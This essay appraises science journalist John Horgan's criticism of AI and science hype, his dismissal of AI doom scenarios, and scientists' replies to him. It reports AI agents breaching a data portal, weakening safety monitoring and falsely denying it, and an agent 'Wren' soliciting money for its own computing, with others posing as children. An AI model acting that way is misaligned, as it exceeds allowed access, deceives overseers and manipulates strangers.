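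Hidden labour also led Horgan to correct himself. In March 2026 he wrote admiringly about riding through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi. A student then alerted him to a *Forbes* report that people in the United States and elsewhere supervise the cars remotely, and he told his readers. According to a column carried by ArcaMax, Waymo's website describes technology "that is always in control from pickup to destination". In the column, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes this claim, pointing to a blackout on 20 December that stranded much of the fleet in San Francisco's streets. The correction is fair, but supervising a car is less work than driving one, and a company that needs one supervisor for many cars has still replaced most of the drivers.

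Some of the labour is well paid. Handshake AI offered Harris between $185 and $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarise scientific papers. Harris called the job "a textbook case of alienated labor", Marx's term for work that degrades or harms the worker. Horgan objects that companies are paying experts to build their own replacements. This objection is different from the complaint about low pay, and it better fits his claim that AI concentrates wealth. Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with doctors, lawyers and physicists by the task, was valued at $10 billion in late 2025, according to a news report Bender cites.

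Horgan is concerned that AI firms have formed partnerships with *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian*, Reuters, Condé Nast and others, and he asks whether media that profit from AI can report on it critically. The same column suggests that they can. Horgan relies on a profile in *The New Yorker*, which Condé Nast publishes, for his claim that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tells people what they want to hear even when it means lying. The deals are a good reason to read the coverage closely, but Horgan gives no example of a story that a partner softened or dropped.

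Horgan has more evidence for his criticism of AI's military use. Bender and Hanna trace AI's military ties to the 1950s, and a few days before his column the Pentagon announced deals with several of the largest technology companies to expand its use of AI. Horgan calls the companies "war profiteers". The contracts show that they profit from military work, but whether that is wrong depends on what the weapons are for, and he doesn't argue the point.

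### The protection racket

Bender and Hanna also classify doom scenarios, in which AI escapes human control and kills or disempowers humanity, as a kind of hype. A story about a machine that could kill everyone makes the machine sound powerful and its makers sound like the only people who can save us. Horgan had made a similar case in a 2023 column that likened AI executives to the mobsters of *The Sopranos*. In his view, they run a protection racket because they promise to protect the public from a threat they are creating. In July 2026 he dismissed the danger of superintelligent robots as "sci-fi bullshit" and said he fears rich, powerful people using AI to become richer and more powerful.

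These two claims conflict, because a protection racket works only if the mobster can burn down the shop. If killer superintelligence is fiction, the executives are frauds. Calling them racketeers implies that the danger is real and that somebody should stop them.

Other people make the same accusation for very different reasons. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (November 2026), the journalist Jeff Jarvis calls the executives cultists who say that their technology could doom humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control over it". Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reports that the venture capitalist accused large AI companies of exploiting sincere fears to shape regulation in their favour. Horgan likes to ask whose interests an idea serves, and that question applies to Andreessen's accusation too, because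 he invests in AI start-ups that regulation could hurt.

Executives have certainly talked about doom, but the fear is much older than their companies. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the first "ultra-intelligent machine" the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Altman himself wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptic's talk from six years before ChatGPT, called the computer that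 takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", much as Horgan does, but answered the argument premise by premise because Stephen Hawking and others believed it.

Many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, who stayed out of the big technology companies, is among the most prominent. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Signatures are a rough measure of belief, however. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 extinction statement, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he expected people to see any dangerous machines coming well in advance. He worried more about attackers finding one flaw that breaks every machine of the same type, and he decided to stop signing group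 statements.

The richest technology companies mostly played down talk of extinction, when they should have joined in if it were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. When California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. By November 2023 Altman was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have used the fear while he needed money and staff and dropped it once regulation became a threat, but that explanation can't apply to Good or Bengio. The public has also reacted badly to the talk, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes the founders as baffled that people took them at their word.

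In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Because people rarely quit a leading AI company to help market it, his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about extinction.

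OpenAI's reports on its own agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are evidence about the machines themselves. *Fortune* counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by mid-October 2026. In one, from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The country's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable", according to *Information Age*. ABC News reported two more in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. None of these incidents came close to killing anyone, and OpenAI chose what to publish. But losing control of software that hides what it has done is the first step in the doom scenario, and it has now happened on a small scale, so "sci-fi" is no longer an adequate description.

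Horgan has shown some interest in opposing views. He announced a public conversation for 6 October 2026 with Robert Wright, whose book *The God Test* he recommended for its ideas on getting the benefits of AI while limiting the damage. Wright shares his concern about the growing power of technology companies. But according to Shermer's summary of the book in *Are We Building a God?* (2026), Wright also thinks self-improving AI systems could speed up progress further, so he takes seriously the kind of machine Horgan dismisses. In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applies the word "doomsaying" both to critics who warn of climate disaster from AI and to executives who warn of extinction. Her use of the word would also cover Horgan, who expects AI's net effects to be catastrophic.

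### Refusing to look

Horgan writes about chatbots but refuses to talk to them. He knows this makes him look like the scholars who wouldn't look through Galileo's telescope because they refused to believe that Jupiter could have moons. In *Anti-anti-AI sentiment*, Belshaw makes a similar complaint about critics who have evidently hardly used a language model. Horgan answers that a reporter can cover the opioid crisis without trying heroin, and that companies design chatbots to be addictive.

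The heroin comparison fits questions about dependence, layoffs or military contracts, which a reporter can study without opening ChatGPT and might study better by keeping some distance. The telescope comparison is better for Horgan's claims about what AI can do. He relies on friends, students and his son for that evidence, although he could get some of it himself in an afternoon. The risk of heroin is also well established, whereas his evidence in these columns that chatbots are addictive is mostly that people around him use them constantly, which is also true of email.

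His alternative is to learn the mathematics of machine learning from Ananthaswamy's book, *Why Machines Learn*, with help from two friends who studied quantum mechanics with him. One of them reminded him of the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the results:

(1, 2, 3) · (4, 5, 6) = 4 + 10 + 18 = 32.

A perceptron, the 1950s ancestor of today's systems, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. It learns by changing the weights when it gets an answer wrong. Knowing this helps to demystify the technology, as Horgan wants, but it won't tell him whether a large model gives sound medical advice. The model's behaviour depends on billions of weights set in training, and people find out what it does mainly by testing it. Horgan himself wonders whether the project is "misplaced reductionism",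 since nobody needs a degree in nuclear physics to know that hydrogen bombs are bad for children. He also admits that his first step was a Google search, which gave him an AI-written overview he hadn't asked for.

By July the book had won him over more than he expected. Horgan compared the experience to his 1985 visit to the Nevada Test Site, where he went as an opponent of nuclear weapons and became entranced by the technical details. He now grants that AI is useful and "kind of cool", and that a ban on it is even less likely than a ban on nuclear weapons. He admires the people who worked out how to make machines learn, but calls it a "bitter irony" that their invention threatens the kind of hard thinking that produced it. These concessions don't weaken his case about power and money, because it doesn't depend on whether AI is interesting.

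### Signal and noise

Horgan's hypothesis that exponentially growing noise will drown the signals can be compared with submission figures from arXiv, the preprint server where scientists post papers before peer review. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap.

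The flood of papers is real, and the moderators' remark supports Horgan's view of what is in it, but the figures don't establish his hypothesis. A doubling over two years fits exponential growth of about 41 percent a year, but it fits equally well with a monthly total that rises by about 10,000 papers each year. The totals also include both good and bad papers, and AI has increased the supply of both. Testing the hypothesis would require grading a sample of papers from each year and measuring how long readers take to find the good ones. The cap is an early attempt to filter papers, and it has been weak so far.

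In September 2026 some of this flood reached Horgan's own inbox. *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026) describes an email from "Wren", an AI agent, about a 2023 *Nature* study that Horgan had once written about, which had found science becoming less disruptive. Wren told him that critics now blamed much of the decline on faulty data, and that the study's team had replied that the critics' own data included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series. It said it had read only the parts outside the paywall, and offered a fuller report for $30. Horgan was impressed, and although he hates chatting with AIs, he wrote back to ask who would get the money. Wren replied that it would, to pay for the computing that kept it running. Horgan then found a *Futurism* article about agents from the same platform that beg strangers for cash, sometimes by pretending to be children.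 He could tell that Wren's news was sound because Russell Funk, who co-wrote the study, had emailed him about the dispute the month before.

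## What scientists and other journalists have answered

In 2016, Horgan told a conference of skeptics to go after harder targets. He began by saying that he hated preaching to the converted, and that if they had been Buddhists, he would have bashed Buddhism. Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist and one of the hosts, answered on The NESS that this made Horgan "a contrarian, not a skeptic". Novella thought that most movements mix good and bad, and that a skeptic should separate them. He also rejected Horgan's choice between critics and cheerleaders, because a person can marvel at what science finds and still object to bad studies. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, called the published talk "contrarian, ill-informed, and misguided" on his blog, Why Evolution Is True.

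Some of this anger went back to Horgan's earlier criticism. He had reviewed one of Coyne's books harshly in the *Wall Street Journal* and had criticised the work of the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss described him as a blogger "with an axe to grind" in Why Evolution Is True's *Krauss on Horgan* (2016).

Horgan's views are steadier than his opening line suggests. In *Meta-Skepticism*, a follow-up column for *Scientific American*, he called himself a "hard-core skeptic and scientific materialist" and disowned the believers in homeopathy and ESP who had congratulated him. He had doubted string theory and psychiatric drugs for about 20 years, whatever his audience. But in *Science journalist recommends going easy on Bigfoot*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) quotes an older column in which Horgan himself worries about becoming a "knee-jerk critic" but decides he is, if anything, not critical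 enough. Gelman agreed with him that relentlessly positive coverage has served science badly.

The skeptics' better argument was that Horgan's hard targets already had plenty of critics. Coyne wrote that opponents of string theory were "a dime a dozen". Novella pointed to almost 40 articles on one skeptical website about overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have done harm. David Gorski, a breast-cancer surgeon who writes for that site, granted that Horgan had "a germ of a good point" about applying skepticism to difficult subjects. He then mentioned that he had recently published an article skeptical of mammography in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. His co-author was Gilbert Welch, whose book *Overdiagnosed* Horgan had told the skeptics to read.

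Gorski also corrected Horgan's claim in the talk that Europeans have lower cancer mortality than Americans and that Americans are over-tested and over-treated. According to Gorski, the overall American death rate from cancer is almost the same as the French and German rates, and the British rate is higher. The United States does worse on lung cancer, but over-testing can't be the reason, because American doctors had only just begun to screen for it, and only in people at very high risk. Gorski accepted that Americans might not be getting their money's worth.

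Horgan replied in an update to the talk that Gorski and Novella attack alternative medicine more aggressively than mainstream medicine, and that Gorski always ends up affirming the value of mammograms, "however limited". He said he put more trust in Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish medical researcher who had concluded that mammograms and antidepressants might do more harm than good. But Gorski, a surgeon, may affirm the value of mammograms because the evidence supports them. To prove a double standard, Horgan would have to show that Gorski accepts weaker evidence for hospital treatments than for homeopathy. The skeptics' figure of 40 articles in eight years, or five a year, doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody compared it with the number on homeopathy. One of Gelman's commenters complained that Horgan had never tried to measure the neglect he alleged.

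Horgan gave some ground on priorities. The master of ceremonies had refused to let him take questions, so he argued with people in the hallway, and several told him that skeptics were more diverse than he had implied. According to MPR News' *Are skeptics skeptical enough?* (2016), he conceded that he could have called the talk "Stuff You Care about Versus Stuff I Care About". This is a large concession, because it reduces the distinction between hard and soft targets to a preference. Coyne thought the distinction failed worst on war, Horgan's hardest target. Researchers can establish that homeopathy doesn't work, but how to deal with ISIS is a political judgement, and opponents of war also spend much of their time preaching to one another.

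### Who is qualified to criticise

Coyne wrote that "you have to know your medicine to be a good critic" of it. In Why Evolution Is True's *HorganGate* (2016) he added that only informed people can analyse string theory or the multiverse. Yet he had also written that he doesn't understand string theory well enough to criticise it, and that he has often said there is no empirical evidence for it. Horgan's criticism of string theory is also mostly that it lacks such evidence, which an outsider can apparently learn by asking physicists what they have observed.

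Horgan is open about his lack of technical training. When his editor ordered a long article on mathematics in 1993, he protested that his degrees were in literature and journalism and that the job would be too hard. He has since tried to learn some of what he missed. In 2020, in his sixties, he took a quantum mechanics course, which he described in his memoir *My Quantum Experiment* (2023). There he met the two friends who now help him with machine learning. Horgan says he isn't starting this new project from scratch, since he studied linear algebra and calculus for the quantum one. A course like this helps a reporter follow an argument between experts, but it doesn't qualify him to judge who is right.

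Horgan defended outsiders' right to challenge scientists in *Everyone, Even Jenny McCarthy, Has the Right to Challenge "Scientific Experts"*, a 2015 column for *Scientific American*. (McCarthy is an actress who campaigned against vaccines; Horgan thinks she grossly overstates their dangers.) He was answering the journalist Chris Mooney, who had written that lay people have "no business" challenging scientific experts. Horgan pointed out that this would silence journalists too. His example was BICEP2, an experiment whose team announced in 2014 that it had found direct evidence of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Stephen Hawking called the result a confirmation of the theory, but Horgan doubted it, and the announcement turned out to be wrong.

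Gorski answered in Science-Based Medicine's *On the right to challenge a medical or scientific consensus* that nobody had denied McCarthy's right to speak, and that the question was how much weight her opinion deserves. He noted that inflation was never settled science the way vaccine safety is. He also cited a commenter's point that professional cosmologists had raised the first serious doubts about BICEP2 on their own blogs. Horgan likewise relied on physicists who were already objecting to the quantum wormhole in 2022.

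Both Mooney and Gorski relied on the sociologist Harry Collins, who distinguishes between knowledge gained from reading papers and "interactional expertise," which people acquire by getting to know a community of scientists so well that they can tell which papers it takes seriously. Gorski thought this required some experience of research in the field. But Collins developed the idea after spending more than a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he learned their culture so well that he fooled some physicists into thinking he was one. Like a science reporter, he was an outsider who asked questions for a living. By Collins's standard, Horgan may have earned a hearing on subjects he has covered for decades, though he has a weaker claim on those he knows mostly from books. Gorski also allowed that an outsider might be a better judge of conflicts of interest, which is the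 part of the job Horgan cares about most.

Horgan returned to the argument in *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political pundits. Tetlock checked 28,000 of their predictions over two decades and found that the pundits did little better than ordinary newspaper readers. The study is good evidence about people who forecast wars and elections, but we can learn little from it about immunologists who report the results of a trial. Tetlock also found that the worst forecasters were those who explain everything with one big theory. That criticism could also apply to Horgan, who has argued since 1996 that the great discoveries are over.

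Another objection is that Horgan doesn't follow his own advice. In Nanoscale's *Lack of self-awareness, thy name is John Horgan* (2014), the physicist Douglas Natelson responded to an earlier version of Horgan's advice to young science writers. He found "some kernels of merit" in it, such as telling reporters to doubt scientists' claims and consider who is making them and why. But he thought it "just nutty" to say that capitalism and militarism shape most American science. Horgan's warning that researchers exaggerate to win fame nearly broke Natelson's "irony-meter", since Horgan had become famous with a book called *The End of Science*.

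Horgan could reply by pointing to the military's large share of federal research money. Natelson is right that the book's title overstates its argument. He also assumes that Horgan wrote it to get attention, with no more evidence than Horgan had when he wondered whether Ray Kurzweil believed his own prophecies.

### The other half of the story

In 2013 Horgan reviewed 30 years of his own reporting and listed the breakthroughs that had come to little, including string theory, miracle drugs for depression and cancer, and genes "for" alcoholism or high IQ. Gary Marcus, whom Horgan would cite seven years later as a critic of AI hype, replied in *The New Yorker* with *Science and Its Skeptics* (Marcus, 2013). He accepted the whole list but objected that it was one-sided. In the same 30 years, HIV had gone from universally fatal to routinely treatable where people could afford the drugs, and astronomers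 had proved that planets orbit other stars.

Marcus made the same complaint about Horgan's statement that much of the peer-reviewed literature is "rotten". He agreed that too many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work, but said Horgan was "missing half the story" because scientists were already trying to fix the problem. In the previous few weeks alone, one group had announced a plan to recheck 50 important studies in cancer biology, a government website had begun a trial of critical comments on papers, and a leading journal had introduced badges for authors who share their data. Marcus thought this change in scientific culture was at least as important as the crisis, and complained that "the prophets of doom" never mention it.

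Horgan usually defends his focus on science's failings by saying that plenty of other people report the good news. This works if his readers also see the positive coverage, and most probably do. It doesn't excuse sweeping statements such as "most peer-reviewed scientific claims are wrong", which he made in the 2016 talk. On the other hand, Marcus's examples were announcements, and a badge on a paper doesn't make its findings true. Scientists also started these reforms because critics, many of them scientists, had made the problem embarrassing.

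Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, coined the word "Horganism" for the belief that the end of science is at hand. The label stuck to Horgan, but it is not a rebuttal. Coyne tried to rebut him by listing what physicists had found since *The End of Science* came out: the accelerating universe, dark energy, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves. Horgan can fairly say that the last two fit his thesis, since experiments confirmed what theorists had predicted decades earlier. The acceleration is harder to reconcile with his thesis because it surprised almost everyone in 1998. "Dark energy" is only a name for whatever causes the acceleration, so Coyne counted one major discovery twice.

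### A bet and an obituary

In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that no unified theory of physics, meaning one that covers all the forces of nature, would win a Nobel Prize by 2020. A column in Scientific American announced that Horgan had won. Kaku was too optimistic, but the result is weak support for Horgan's end-of-science thesis, because Nobel committees wait for experimental confirmation, often for many years. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and the prize for it came in 2013. Even a correct unified theory published on the day of the bet would probably have missed the deadline.

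Horgan (1993) made a bolder prediction in "The Death of Proof", his October cover story for *Scientific American*. His editor wanted a major article on mathematics because Andrew Wiles had just announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, a problem more than 350 years old. Horgan asked whether there was still "a place for absolute certainty" now that computers were changing how mathematicians discover and prove things. He argued that proofs were becoming too long and specialised for more than a few people to check. Mathematicians were also experimenting on computers, and funding agencies wanted applications, where it matters more that a method works than that anyone has proved it. In a sidebar, Horgan asked whether Wiles's proof was "A Splendid Anachronism?"

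Horgan's article "The Death of Proof" made mathematicians furious. One of his sources, David Hoffman, wrote to the magazine that it "defies logic and accuracy in favor of controversy and sensationalism". Hoffman used computers to study minimal surfaces, the smallest continuous surfaces that obey certain rules. In the mid-1990s he and Hermann Karcher found one that looked real on the computer but turned out to have gaps. They named it the Horgan surface, a joke with a serious point about how computer pictures can mislead. Horgan (2024), in *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"*, enjoys adding that Hoffman and Karcher didn't prove that the surface doesn't exist. Another mathematician, Matthias Weber, proved it in 1998.

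By 2019 Horgan's 1993 article looked plainly wrong. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist whose work it covered, noted in Computational Complexity's *QED* (2019) that traditional proofs had survived. Aaronson listed famous problems that mathematicians had solved by proof since 1993, and said that writing machine-checkable proofs took a huge amount of time and gave almost no new insight. Peter Woit told Horgan that he saw no evidence that software was any closer to competing with leading mathematicians than it had been in 1993.

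The machine proofs of 2026 have made those last two judgements out of date, and Horgan looks more perceptive than he did seven years ago. He saw early that computers would become central to mathematics and that people would struggle to follow the results. But he was wrong that proof and certainty would die. AI systems now produce proofs in enormous quantities. Absolute certainty, or something very close to it, has also done well, because Lean gives mathematicians more reason to trust the unreadably long proof of the Riemann hypothesis than they had to trust most proofs in 1993.

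Human understanding is the part of mathematics in danger, and Horgan put this better in 2024 than in 1993. In 2024 he wrote that artificial mathematicians might construct proofs beyond human comprehension, which would depress anyone who thinks mathematics is meant to illuminate. The mathematician Collas (2026) makes a similar distinction. He argues that mathematics is unusually well placed to check AI companies' claims, because a proof needs nobody's permission. He also thinks it is unusually exposed, because institutions have never known how to fund the work of reaching a shared understanding.

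### Minsky's answer

Few AI researchers seem to have answered Horgan directly. The sharpest reply came from Marvin Minsky, when Horgan spent a day with him at MIT in May 1993. Horgan recounts their exchange in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026), a revised version of his profile in *The End of Science*. Horgan asked what scientists would do once they had a final theory of the mind. Minsky called the worry "pitiful" and said that people would soon build machines that surpass them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words," with no sign of irony that Horgan could see.

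One of Minsky's former associates had begged Horgan not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks, and to use one only if Minsky said it three times. Horgan reports him making this insult only once. It still contains an argument, which is that a discovery is worth the same whoever makes it. That seems right for a cancer drug, but wrong if the value lies in a person's own insight, as Michael Harris thinks it does in mathematics. Horgan's recent complaint that AI is catastrophic for science because it works so well depends on valuing personal insight in this way, as he already did 33 years ago.

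Minsky also answered the claim that minds are too mysterious to explain. Before Pasteur, he said, people had insisted that life was different and could not be explained mechanically. But he doubted that he could ever know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, because he would need all of Ma's memories and would then no longer be Minsky. Horgan takes this as an admission that minds are "irreducible and unknowable". Minsky's remark shows only that one person can't have another's experience, which is compatible with a complete explanation of how both brains work.

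### Are science reporters cheerleaders?

Horgan's critics disagree with him about who produces the hype. Novella said that the idea of a single gene for a complex trait was "a fiction of the media". Horgan replied that the chief promoter of the "gay gene" and the "God gene" was Dean Hamer, a geneticist at the National Cancer Institute, and that journalists mostly amplify what scientists tell them. Hamer's example shows that reporters didn't invent all of these claims, but one geneticist isn't enough to show that hype usually starts with scientists.

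Other observers share Horgan's low opinion of the coverage. Matthew Nisbet, who studies communication at Northeastern University, wrote to him in 2015 that liberal commentators tend to put scientists "on a sacred pedestal". Nisbet cited the journalist Gary Taubes as a useful outside critic, who helped push scientists to reconsider their beliefs about diet and obesity. Yarden Katz went further in an article on science coverage, which he and Gelman discussed in 2017 in Statistical Modeling's *Cheerleading with an agenda*. Katz thought science journalism "was born as a cheerleading enterprise", with much the same attitude as public relations. Gelman agreed that there had been no earlier age of critical reporting but thought the golden age was happening now, which Katz wasn't ready to say.

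A reporter who signed as Sharon objected in the comments that many of her colleagues had stopped cheerleading long ago, if they ever did it. She linked to stories for the health news site STAT and the *Boston Globe* in which she questioned the design and assumptions of published studies. She also asked why an occasional story saying that some science is "pretty cool" should count as an agenda. One reader praised her work but thought cheerleading was still the default, and another pointed out that nobody has good figures on how much reporting is sound. Horgan doesn't have them either, so his view that the profession is full of cheerleaders is an informed impression.

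In 2026 an essay in Boston Review made the same charge about AI. It accused *Science* and *Nature* of repeating the industry's talking points, and also cited a *New York Times* headline, "AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too". Within months AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the headline was right. But reporters who repeat a company's forecast without testing it do their job badly even when it comes true.
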